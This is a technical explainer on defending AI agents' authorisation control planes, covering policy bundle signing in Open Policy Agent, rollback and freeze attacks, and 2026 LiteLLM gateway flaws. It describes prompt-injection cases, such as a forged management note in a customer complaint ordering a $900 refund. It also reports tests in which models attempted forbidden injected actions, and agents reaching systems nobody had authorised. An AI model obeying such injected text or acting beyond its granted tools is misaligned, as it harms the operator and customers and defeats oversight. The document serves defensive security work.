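# Threats to the authorisation control plane of AI agents: policy tampering, fail-open behaviour, identity spoofing and SDK bypass

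## What an authorisation control plane does and where it can be attacked

An authorisation control plane is the software that decides whether each action an AI agent proposes may go ahead. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that send an email, query a database, change a file or move money. The model reads a task and proposes a call to one of these tools, with arguments such as an amount, an address or a file name, and the software around the model carries out the call. The control plane consists of the components that write, distribute and evaluate the rules on such calls, and the identities and keys those components rely on.

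The number of tools for AI agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A rising share of these tools act on other systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in 2026, agents under test reached systems nobody had authorised them to use.

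### One tool call from proposal to refund

For example, an online shop might let its support agent refund customers up to $100. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The model reads the message and the order, then proposes calling the refund tool to return $60 to the card used to buy the lamp. This proposal is only structured text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet.

The enforcement point, the component that stops or releases a call, intercepts each proposed call before it reaches the tool and sends the details to the policy engine, which returns allow or deny. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, a platform for running software across many machines. In that design, the request to the policy engine contains the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and the session attributes, and the engine is a general-purpose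 product such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar. The request has to include the arguments because they usually determine whether a call is harmful. In the paper's example, a command that sets how many copies of a service should run is routine at most values but switches the service off at zero. Similarly, a $60 refund and a $60,000 refund are calls to the same tool.

Even a rule as plain as "up to $100" turns out to need several checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built a small combined policy engine and enforcement point for payment agents, called ScopeGate, which goes through them in order:

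1. The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool that it does not list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, must appear on a list that the operator wrote.
3. The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. The call must come with a key that prevents the same payment from going out twice.
5. Any failed check, and any error along the way, produces a denial.

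An early prototype's amount check tested only whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. This let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because computer arithmetic treats "greater than" as false for NaN. The repaired version accepts an amount only after confirming that it lies in range.

If the engine returns allow, the enforcement point releases the call, the tool contacts the payment provider and the customer gets $60. If the model had proposed $600, the engine would have returned deny and no money would have moved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division between engine and enforcement point in zero-trust networks, where a request's network location does not make it trusted. The whole chain has to be fast because it runs on every request, and the same source puts its total time at milliseconds.

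The decision also depends on three other components, each of which reaches the control plane in a different way. One is the policy bundle, a versioned package of rules and data that the engine downloads and loads. Some systems check the bundle's signature before loading it. The shop's $100 ceiling is in the bundle, so staff, or anyone who gains their access, can raise it to $150 for every agent at once without changing any agent's code.

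The agent's credential identifies the caller, for example as the support agent rather than the warehouse agent, so that the engine applies the right rules. It is often a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

The hook is a function that the agent framework runs before each tool call and that can block the call. It usually comes with the software development kit (SDK), the library through which the agent program calls models and tools. The hook puts the enforcement point where the call's arguments are visible. Mellafe Zuvic found callbacks in the LangChain framework that look like hooks and let a developer observe a call, but their return value does not stop it.

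An operator can also put the enforcement point in a helper process next to the agent, or in a gateway, a separate service through which tool calls must pass. Mellafe Zuvic correctly holds that the placement makes no difference to security as long as every call with side effects passes the check, but this condition is hard to meet. A hook runs inside the agent's own program, where other code may be able to reach the payment provider directly, and an agent can bypass a gateway if it has another route to the network.

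### Why a valid identity is not enough

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether a particular call may run. Sharma and Shah (2026) write in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*: "Authentication identifies an actor; authority defines what the actor may do." Ordinary software can often treat the two together without much trouble because an authenticated program does what its programmers wrote, whereas an agent does what a model proposes after reading text from strangers.

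Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads in order to redirect what it does. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a coding assistant that a user asks to set up a popular software project. Someone has added a line to the project's description telling the AI to fetch and run a program, and the assistant may treat that line as part of its task. In the shop example, the customer's complaint might contain a paragraph written to look like a note from management, ordering a refund of $900 to a different account. If the model obeys it, the refund request comes from the real support agent, with a valid credential, and refunds are its job. Authentication therefore succeeds, and only a rule on the amount and the destination can stop the payment.

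Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents, and found that none of this common agent software applied such a rule by default. All of them let developers choose which tools or actions an agent gets, but developers had to add any check that compared the concrete values in a call with a policy and refused the call if it failed. The paper does not claim that this is a vulnerability, because the products' documented design leaves the check to the developer. It does show that LangChain's default handling allowed an unauthorised change of payout account that ScopeGate denied.

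The same paper reports a test of 27 models against injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a shop might choose for high volumes of messages, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The tests ran in a sandbox, and results varied widely between models (one flagship model never attempted the action). ScopeGate blocked all 48 crafted calls and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that could learn from each refusal, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool's author also designed the tests and the payments were simulated. The reading of the frameworks' code does not depend on any of these figures, and anyone can repeat it. The check would still be needed if models attempted such actions much less often, since a fraudster whose first message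 fails can write another.

The check cannot tell an honest complaint from an invented one. A customer who talks the agent into a $90 refund for an undamaged lamp stays under the ceiling, and the engine returns allow. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the general situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The ceiling limits the loss to $100 a call but does not limit the number of calls. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that existing policy engines evaluate each request alone and so cannot detect that ten permitted refunds add up to a fraud. Tallam proposes an engine that keeps track of the session, arguing that the alternative, sending the engine a running total with every request, is slow and error-prone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and count limits on accumulated actions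 among the main unsolved problems.

### The confused deputy

The misled refund agent is an example of what security engineers called a confused deputy long before language models existed: a privileged program that someone steers into using its powers on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

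Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who started it, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on. The fault was therefore not in any single line of its code. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they were entitled to write.

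Agents reproduce the problem in two forms. In one, the text that does the steering comes from a third party, as with the forged note from management. In the other, the user does it simply by asking. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has an employee request everybody's salaries from an agent with access to the personnel database. If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, a confused deputy exists when

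(user, database) ∉ R, but (agent, database) ∈ R,

and the agent fetches the data anyway. The cure for this case is to apply the user's permissions and not the agent's. Tallam generalises it to longer chains, in which a person instructs one agent and that agent instructs another: whoever stands at the end holds only those permissions that everyone along the chain has.

This rule does not quite fit the shop, because customers have no right to issue refunds and an agent restricted to the customer's permissions could never pay one. The agent's authority comes from the shop, and the policy has to limit it to refunding this customer's own order, to the card that paid for it, for no more than $100. The model must not supply those facts. Mellafe Zuvic rightly requires every ceiling and every list of approved accounts to come from the operator, because an injection that can corrupt a proposed call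 could also corrupt a rule written by the model.

### The reference monitor and the four attack classes

The standard for judging any such check comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed malicious users who already had legitimate access, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine. That focus makes it a good fit for agents. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested.

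A later formulation turns these three requirements into four: non-bypassable, evaluable, always invoked and tamper-proof. Complete mediation is the property that every route to a protected action passes through the check.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the checking mechanism did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Designers of agent software still use the same requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for a checking program that runs as a separate process, is the only connection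 between model and tools, and applies fixed rules in a fixed order. The claim holds for deployments that have no other connection between the two.

Anderson also stated that the concept assumes "positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times" and hardware that works. The four ways of defeating a control plane follow from the requirements and these assumptions.

If the mechanism is not tamper-proof, an attacker can alter the rules, which is called policy tampering. For example, if an attacker raises the refund limit from $100 to $10,000, every component still works as designed, but the system approves fraudulent refunds of up to $10,000.

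A system may fail to check every call because some checks start but never finish. If the engine is down or stops with an error and the enforcement point still releases the call, the system fails open. A fail-closed system refuses the call, and operators have to choose between the two behaviours. Anderson's panel assumed working equipment and thought that faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. That may have been fair for a single mainframe, but a control plane spread over several network services has many more parts that can stop responding.

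If the mechanism can be bypassed, the call can reach the payment provider without passing through an enforcement point. This is SDK bypass when the check is a hook in the agent's library. A policy that denies everything by default doesn't help, because no policy decision is made for such a call, as *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out. The paper recommends an audit that lists every path by which an agent can affect anything outside its boundary. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a shared enforcement layer for many agents, accordingly limits its guarantee to actions that go through its own wrappers and hooks.

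If the caller is misidentified, the engine applies its policy correctly but to the wrong identity. An attacker can cause this by identity spoofing. For example, anyone who presents the support agent's credential can issue the refunds that agent is allowed to issue.

Evaluability determines whether the operator finds the other faults before someone else does, as with ScopeGate's faulty comparison, but it does not create its own class of attack. Prompt injection is harder to classify. Surapani and colleagues call it an authorisation bypass because the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. That description fits an agent whose calls are not individually checked. If each call is checked, the engine can still refuse an injected one, so the control plane remains intact unless the agent finds a way to change the rules, assume another identity or bypass the enforcement point.

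### Who the attackers are

Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of adversary for agent systems in general, including suppliers of poisoned components and compromised outside services. For the control plane, the attacker's starting position matters most, and there are four to consider.

- An outsider has no rights in the system. Such a person can write to the agent as a customer does, look for an administrative interface that the operator left exposed, or use a stolen or forged credential.
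- An insider with policy rights can raise the refund ceiling through the proper channel, and the resulting bundle is formally in order. Technical protection against altered bundles does little here unless a second person has to approve the change.
- Someone who controls the agent's host, the machine on which it runs, can read its tokens, switch off its hooks and call tools directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a valid identity on a compromised device still authenticates. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* therefore advises against relying solely on statements of identity that originate inside the boundary under control.
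- A prompt-injected agent is at first the weakest of the four, because the person behind it controls some text and no code. Everything then depends on the agent's tools. The refund agent can only propose refunds, whereas an agent with a command line may be able to edit the file that contains its own policy, which is why *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* wants the policy store kept out of reach of the agents that it governs.

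## Tampering with policy bundles: signing in Open Policy Agent

Keeping the policy store out of the agents' reach protects the rules only in the store. Each policy engine works from its own copy, which has to travel over a network. Open Policy Agent (OPA) can download its rules as a file, called a bundle, from almost any web server. In the example in the project's documentation, *Bundles*, OPA checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds and applies it without restarting. If the shop's staff lower the refund ceiling, the new figure reaches every agent in well under a minute, but so does a figure set by anyone else who can replace the bundle on the server.

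More people and programs are often in that position than operators realise. The documentation's sample permissions for Amazon's cloud storage let an engine upload bundles as well as download them, which is useful for testing. For production, the documentation advises granting only the download permission. If engines can also upload, an attacker who broke into one engine's machine could overwrite the bundle that all the other engines download.

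A digital signature removes the need to trust the server. The operator signs the bundle on a well-guarded machine, and each engine checks the signature before it loads the rules.

### How OPA signs and checks a bundle

A bundle is a compressed archive. The shop's might contain a manifest that describes the bundle, a rule file that compares each refund with a ceiling, and a data file that sets the ceiling at 100. Signing it takes three steps:

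1. The signing tool calculates a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change. It parses structured data files and sorts their fields alphabetically first, so that extra spaces don't alter the result.
2. It lists the file names, their hashes and the hash algorithm in a JSON Web Token, a standard format for signed statements, and signs the token with the operator's private key.
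3. It stores the token in a file named .signatures.json, which travels inside the bundle.

The signing command uses SHA-256 for hashing and RS256 for signatures by default, according to Open Policy Agent's *opa-sign*, a manual page from January 2023. With RS256, the engines hold only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The command also accepts algorithms that rely on a single shared secret. These are a poor choice for a fleet of engines, because every machine that can check a bundle could also sign one. OPA also supports the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but there is no good reason to use either here, because researchers have constructed different files with the same hash for both.

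When a signed bundle arrives, OPA checks the token's signature with the public key. It then compares the list of files in the token with the files in the bundle, which must match exactly, and recalculates each hash. If any check fails, OPA keeps the bundle it already has and reports the failure. If an attacker on the server changes the shop's ceiling from 100 to 10,000, the data file's hash no longer matches the one in the token. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the token, the signature check fails.

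The token can also contain a key identifier, which specifies the public key OPA should use, and a scope. OPA looks for a key identifier on its command line first, then in its configuration, and uses the token's only if neither has one. The operator installs the keys separately from the bundle, so an attacker cannot supply their own key along with a forged signature. The scope is a label, and if the token has one, it must exactly match the label the operator gave OPA. A shop that signs the bundles for its refund agent and its warehouse agent with the same key could give them different scopes. The refund agent's engine would then reject a genuine bundle meant for the warehouse agent.

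### Signed, unsigned and partial bundles

OPA does not require signatures unless the operator configures it to. Open Policy Agent documents four cases:

| Bundle | Engine's configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | No verification | OPA loads the bundle without a check |
| Unsigned | Verification | OPA refuses the bundle |
| Signed | No verification | OPA refuses the bundle |
| Signed | Verification | OPA loads the bundle if every check succeeds |

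An engine with no verification settings rejects signed bundles. This catches a common mistake, because an organisation that starts signing its bundles but forgets to configure its engines soon finds that they have stopped accepting updates. This rejection does not protect against an attacker, who can delete the signature file and leave the engine with an ordinary unsigned bundle. Only an engine configured to require a signature will detect that it is missing. Testing won't reveal the gap either, since the commands developers use to try out rules before release do not verify signatures.

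Delta bundles are a further exception because OPA cannot sign them. A delta bundle contains changes to the engine's data instead of a complete copy, which saves bandwidth when only a few entries have changed. Delta bundles cannot change rules, but the shop's ceiling is a piece of data, so a patch could raise it to 10,000. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data in the engine's memory.

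By the general rule in the table, an engine that requires signatures should refuse every delta bundle. The documentation lists the lack of signing only as a current limitation and does not describe how such an engine handles a delta bundle. This matters even to operators who never use delta bundles, because a compromised server could send one anyway. Anyone who relies on signatures should test this case on their own engines.

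### Rollback: an old bundle with a valid signature

Suppose version 11 of the shop's bundle allows refunds of up to $500. After a run of fraudulent claims, staff publish version 12, which lowers the limit to $100. An attacker without the signing key then takes over the bundle server, finds version 11 among the old files, and delivers it to engines already running version 12.

OPA checks the signature, which is valid because the shop made it, and finds that the file list and every hash match. It then replaces version 12 with version 11, so the agents can again pay out $500. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the signature proves only that the shop approved the bundle, not that the shop still wants it in use.

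The standard treatment of this problem comes from The Update Framework, a specification for software update systems. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. The specification applies equally well to policies because it does not depend on what the delivered files contain. The Update Framework's *Security* defines a rollback attack as one in which the attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen.

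The defence is a monotonic version number, one that only ever goes up. The publisher puts a whole number in the signed part of each release, and the client remembers the number of the release that it trusts. A new release with number n replaces the trusted release t only if

n > t.

For the old bundle, n = 11 and t = 12, so the engine rejects it. The attacker cannot relabel it as version 13, because the number is inside the signed part and any change breaks the signature. The client also has to write the trusted number to permanent storage, because otherwise an attacker could erase it by forcing a restart.

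The signature covers the revision field in OPA's manifest, but the field is free text. The documentation's example is a Git commit identifier, which doesn't indicate whether one revision is newer than another. None of OPA's documented verification steps compares revisions. The token can also record its signing time, but OPA ignores that time during verification. An operator who wants rollback protection has to add it, either through OPA's support for custom verification code or by fetching bundles with a client that follows The Update Framework.

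The version rule still lets the shop go back to $500 if staff publish the old rules again as version 13.

It does allow a different attack, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. If attackers publish a release numbered 1,000,000, the clients that accept it will treat the shop's real version 13 as a rollback and refuse it. The framework's remedy is for the operator to replace the affected signing keys after regaining control. Clients then delete the inflated version numbers they had stored.

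Comparing versions is simple, but programmers have still got it wrong. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the Go implementation of The Update Framework, which did not correctly check for rollbacks in most types of metadata, so an attacker could force clients to install older software. An operator who adds a version check to OPA should test it with an old bundle that has a valid signature.

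### Freeze: withholding the new bundle

An attacker who controls the server can also keep the engines on version 11 by never delivering version 12. When OPA requests a new bundle, the server can reply that nothing has changed. This is the usual reply, so it doesn't look suspicious. The version rule doesn't help, because the engine never receives a version number lower than the one it last accepted.

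The Update Framework addresses this by giving every signed file an expiry date, after which a client must not trust it. The framework also includes a small timestamp file that identifies the current release, and an automated process signs this file again at frequent intervals. A client can confirm that it is up to date as long as fresh timestamps arrive, and can detect a problem if they stop.

For example, the shop might sign a new timestamp every hour and let each one expire after 24 hours. The timestamp signed at 11.30 on Monday names version 11. The shop publishes version 12 at noon, and the attacker withholds both the bundle and all later timestamps. The engines go on allowing $500 refunds until 11.30 on Tuesday, when the last timestamp they received expires. If each timestamp lasted only one hour, they would detect the problem at 12.30 on Monday. However, a brief fault in the signing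 process could then also cause the timestamp to expire, even with no attacker involved.

Signing every hour requires keeping a key on a networked machine, where it is easier to steal. The framework therefore gives the timestamp its own key, which cannot approve new rules. A thief could use it to prolong a freeze, but not to raise the ceiling to $10,000.

Expiry also covers a weakness of the version rule. A newly installed engine has no earlier version number to compare with, so it might accept version 11 as its first bundle. If version 11's timestamp has expired, the engine will refuse it. Expiry checks depend on the engine's clock being correct, and the framework lists clients with wrong clocks among its open questions.

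An expired timestamp indicates that the engine may have missed an update, but does not supply the update. The framework stops the process, reports a possible freeze attack and leaves the next step to the application. A policy engine can then refuse all refunds or continue with the last-known-good policy, the same choice it has in an ordinary outage.

### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

These checks work only if unauthorised people can't sign bundles. If an attacker steals the shop's signing key, they can sign a version 13 with a ceiling of $10,000, and every engine will accept it as a normal update.

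The Update Framework limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the work among several roles, each with its own keys. The root role determines which keys the other roles may use. The targets role approves the files and can delegate some of that authority, so that the warehouse team's key, for example, works only for warehouse rules. Each role can also have a threshold, which is the number of different keys that must sign a file before clients accept it. With three keys and a threshold of two, someone who steals one key cannot sign anything that clients will accept.

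When root keys are replaced, the new list must have enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. In the framework's example, the old list has a threshold of two and the new list a threshold of three, so the change needs at least two old signatures and three new ones. An engine that has been offline for a long time goes through each intermediate list in order until it reaches the latest. If attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, safe recovery is "nearly impossible" according to the specification, which therefore calls for operators to keep those keys offline.

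An insider with permission to sign can tamper with a policy without stealing a key, and an honest employee can do the same damage by accidentally typing an extra zero. A threshold of two signatures guards against both by requiring two people to approve each change, as long as different people hold the keys. The framework counts each key only once, so one person cannot reach the threshold by signing twice with the same key. The second approval adds very little if the approver accepts every request within seconds without reading the change.

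OPA cannot enforce two-person approval by itself, since a bundle can currently have only one signature. The shop could use a signing service that holds the private key and signs a bundle only after two people have approved it. The service then becomes the obvious target, but it is easier to guard and monitor than a key on several employees' laptops. Operators can also sign bundles with outside tools. Gazit's *Securing the Software Supply Chain For Policy-as-Code* recommends packaging them as container images, a common format for distributing software, and signing them with a tool called cosign. It adds that somebody must verify the signature before running the policy, a step that is easy to skip when the signing happens outside OPA.

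A transparency log makes misuse of a signing key easier to detect. It is an append-only record of signed releases, designed so that nobody can remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a design record for distributing agent policies, would require the engine's loader to refuse any bundle missing from the log. Someone who stole the key could then not send a targeted bundle to one engine without leaving a public trace. The log must also reject any bundle that has the same publisher, name and version as an existing one but different contents.

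Microsoft argues that this rule, together with a minimum version and a local list of revoked bundles and keys, stops a thief from republishing an existing version. That is right, but the thief can instead sign and log a new version 13, which passes the checks until somebody notices that the shop never released it and revokes it. A log is therefore useful only if someone compares it with the shop's own releases, preferably with an automatic alarm.

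### Data and settings outside the signature

Many decisions depend on facts that no bundle contains. The shop's rule may limit a refund to the price of the order, which the engine must get from the order database. If an attacker changes the recorded price of an order for a $60 lamp to $100, the engine will correctly apply the signed rule and approve a $100 refund.

By default, the bundle defines everything in OPA's memory, and outside programs cannot change what it loaded. To add data from elsewhere, the operator must state in the manifest which parts of the memory belong to the bundle, which leaves the rest open to other sources. A sensible arrangement keeps the ceiling and the list of approved accounts in the signed part and leaves only facts that change from minute to minute outside it. The services that supply those facts need their own authentication and limits on who can edit the facts.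 *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) states a similar condition in a conceptual model of agent authorisation, whose guarantees hold only if the keys are intact and trustworthy components attest to the inputs to each decision.

The signature also doesn't cover the settings that turn verification on. A manual page for Open Policy Agent lists a start-up option that disables the signature check for bundles. According to its *CLI Reference*, operators can set such options through environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. Someone who can edit the engine's start-up settings can therefore disable the check without stealing a key. An engineer could create the same weakness by disabling the check during an emergency and forgetting to restore it.

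Some operators manage these settings centrally, which gives attackers another way in. OPA can download its configuration in a discovery bundle, which may include the public keys for verifying all the other bundles. Open Policy Agent's *Discovery* recommends signing discovery bundles for this reason, but OPA does not enforce this. If an operator leaves the discovery bundle unsigned, an attacker can replace the public key with their own and sign any rules they like, and OPA will accept those rules as valid.

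The key for the discovery bundle must come from the engine's initial configuration, and a downloaded configuration cannot change it. Every chain of signatures ends with a file like this, which the operator must protect by other means. Operators can build the initial configuration into a read-only system image, require a review for every change to it, and raise an alarm if a running engine's settings differ from the approved ones. These measures protect against an attacker who can write to one directory or one deployment file, but not against someone with full control of the engine's machine, who can replace OPA itself. Changes that an attacker makes through an administration interface need separate defences.

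### Microsoft's design for refusing unverified policies

Microsoft's design record, dated 29 May 2026, combines most of these defences. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes as an open-source project for enforcing policy on tool calls. The record begins by describing a weakness in the toolkit, which loads any syntactically valid policy file on disk without checking its signature, publisher or hash. According to Microsoft, an attacker who can write to the policy directory "silently changes what governs every agent in the deployment".

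Under the proposed design, the loader would run a fixed series of checks on every bundle, and any failure would stop the bundle from loading, with no option to issue a warning and continue. The main checks are these:

- The publisher must appear in a local trust file, together with the fingerprint of the key that signed the bundle. The trust file is empty by default.
- The signature and the hash of every file must be correct.
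- The bundle must contain only the kinds of rule that this publisher may change. The loader works this out from the rules themselves and ignores what the publisher claims about them.
- The version must be no lower than a minimum in the trust file, and the bundle no older than a set age, by default 365 days.
- The bundle must be in the transparency log, and neither the publisher nor the operator may have revoked it.
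- Unless the address of the bundle already identifies its exact contents, the bundle's hash must match the one in a lockfile, a file that records exactly which bundles the operator installed.

OPA also refuses a bundle that fails verification, so the difference is smaller than the strict wording suggests. It is clearest when the operator has configured nothing, because OPA then accepts unsigned bundles from its server, while Microsoft's loader would accept no bundles at all. Microsoft's default is safer, though the company concedes that it will frustrate new users.

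The rollback from version 12 to version 11 would also fail. If the trust file sets the minimum at 12, the version check stops it. Even if staff had left the minimum at 10, version 11 would not match the hash of version 12 in the lockfile. However, the lockfile makes updates slower. With OPA, the shop can publish a lower ceiling that takes effect within seconds, but under Microsoft's design it must also get a new lockfile to every deployment. During a wave of fraud, that delay could cost the shop more than the attack the lockfile prevents.

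An age limit of 365 days protects against a freeze far less well than a timestamp that expires after a day. The lockfile partly compensates, because it reaches the agents by a different route from the bundle. Once a deployment's lockfile names version 12, a server that delivers only version 11 causes a visible failure.

Revocation has a similar gap. To avoid contacting the log on every load, the design stores in the lockfile a proof that the bundle was in the log at installation. That proof cannot show whether the publisher later revoked the bundle. An offline deployment would depend on its operator to learn of the revocation and add it to the local list.

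The design also requires only one signature per bundle, so two-person approval would have to happen elsewhere, for instance in the review of changes to the lockfile. The trust file is also unsigned. The loader would record the file's hash and modification time at every start, which would help a later investigation but would not prevent edits. Microsoft lists a signed trust file as later work.

The toolkit included none of this distribution design when Microsoft published the record. The record is marked "proposed" and lists the code for bundles, trust files and lockfiles as follow-up work. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the project's index of such documents, reserves "accepted" for implemented designs and still listed this one as proposed on 7 June 2026. The record's claim that the toolkit already has every building block it needs is also doubtful, because two of them, the method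 for finding a publisher's keys and the scheme for hashing and logging policies, come from earlier records that the index also listed as under review. An operator using the toolkit at that point had to protect its policy files with ordinary file permissions and read-only images.

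## Taking over a gateway's settings: the LiteLLM flaws of 2026

Many services that apply rules to agents let administrators change those rules while the service is running. If the administration interface accepts changes from unauthorised users, an attacker can rewrite the rules without touching the policy file or the server that delivers it. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, had several flaws of this kind in 2026.

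Applications send their requests to LiteLLM instead of directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and LiteLLM forwards each one in the format the provider expects. It also connects agents to MCP servers, which offer them tools. About a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, according to company data cited in *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz.

The online shop might run its support agent, its warehouse agent and its marketing team's writing tool through one LiteLLM gateway. Each gets a LiteLLM key, while the model providers' keys stay in the gateway. A prompt-injected support agent therefore can't leak an OpenAI key or use one to bypass the gateway, and staff can cut off one application without disturbing the others. But a single server then holds the provider keys, the credentials for connected tools, every user's role and the settings that determine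 who may use what. According to The Hacker News (2026), a takeover of that server exposes every provider key, the secrets that decrypt the stored credentials, and every prompt and response that passes through.

### Three flaws and their causes

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check in LiteLLM. The administrative function that changes the gateway's settings while it runs checked that the caller had a valid key, but not that the caller was an administrator. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that even users with read-only access could reach it. At the shop, a temporary worker with a key for drafting product descriptions could have changed the settings that governed every agent.

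According to MITRE's catalogue entry, *LiteLLM affected by privilege escalation via unrestricted proxy configuration endpoint* (2026), such a user could read files on the server, replace the administrator's user name and password, and make the gateway run the attacker's code. The last is the worst, because code running inside the gateway can read any key the gateway uses and bypass any rule it enforces.

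At least two teams found the flaw. Müller, in *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, says the consultancy SEC Consult found it on 24 February 2026. The firm wrote to BerriAI two days later, but BerriAI confirmed receipt only on 10 March, after a second message. It released a patched test version on 1 April. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own account, credit the security firm Lakera with finding the flaw. BerriAI fixed it by requiring the administrator role.

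CVE-2026-59822 was an authentication bypass at the endpoint through which agents reach their tools. This endpoint has its own login check, separate from the rest of LiteLLM, and accepts either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM passes outside tokens on to the tool server. A token that fails as a LiteLLM key may still be valid at GitHub, so the programmers did not want the gateway to refuse the request when that check failed. Their code replaced the failed result with an empty identity and continued without checking that the token was valid anywhere, which let outsiders get in with an invented token.

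According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773*, which appears to describe the same fault under a second number, the attacker could reach only tool servers that the operator had opened to all keys. Shriki notes that LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. Those tools are low-risk only as long as every caller is a member of staff. An outsider could call the tools on those servers as well as list them, so if the shop had opened its refund tool to all keys, only the checks behind the gateway could have stopped the refunds.

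CVE-2026-59823 let a user choose the address to which the gateway sent a request meant for a model provider. Because the gateway still attached the provider's key, an attacker could enter their own server's address and receive the key. The flaw's severity score is only 5.3 out of 10, which seems low for a gateway whose main purpose is to guard those keys. As the security company Check Point points out in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, a provider key gives direct, billable access with no further login.

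LiteLLM had nearly the same flaw before. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) describes how a user-supplied address could divert the OpenAI key in an earlier version, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) lists another redirection flaw from September 2026. A more lasting repair would tie each key to its provider's address, so that the gateway never sends the key anywhere else.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Severity (out of 10) | Affected versions | Dates in 2026 |
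|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any valid LiteLLM key | 8.7 | Before 1.83.0 | Catalogue entry 6 April |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access only | 8.8 | Before 1.84.0 | Catalogue entry 8 July |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any valid LiteLLM key | 5.3 | Before 1.83.9 | Fix 17 April, Check Point's analysis 13 October |

The scores for the first two flaws use version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Under version 3, CVE-2026-35029 scores 8.8 in MITRE's entry, and the authentication bypass scores 8.2 in *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a page from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute.

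Several press reports give version 1.83.9 as the fix for both flaws in Check Point's analysis because it is the first to contain both repairs, while Clubic's *LiteLLM* lists the two separately. An operator who upgraded only to 1.83.9 would still have the authentication bypass. Red Hat's entry gives 1.81.16 as the repaired version, but MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) gives 1.84.0 for CVE-2026-59822, and the higher version is the safer choice.

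### Why a signature on the settings does not help

Suppose the shop keeps the gateway's settings in a signed file, and the gateway verifies the signature when it starts at nine. At ten, the temporary worker uses the administrative function to add a tool to their own key. This changes the gateway's settings in memory or in its database, but not in the file. At eleven, an auditor checks the file's signature and finds it valid, although the gateway's settings no longer match the file. Restarting the gateway may not undo the change, because the gateway will load it again if it was saved in the database.

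The gateway could instead require every change to be signed with a key that it does not hold. This would have stopped the temporary worker, but it only works if the programmers put the signature check on every function that can change a setting. CVE-2026-35029 arose because they left out a much simpler check on one such function.

### Evidence of exploitation

On 2 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2026-59822 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's alert, which the Czech site Viry.cz reproduces, cites "evidence of active exploitation" but gives no number of victims. CISA had recorded no exploitation in its assessment in the MITRE entry on 9 July, the day after the flaw became public.

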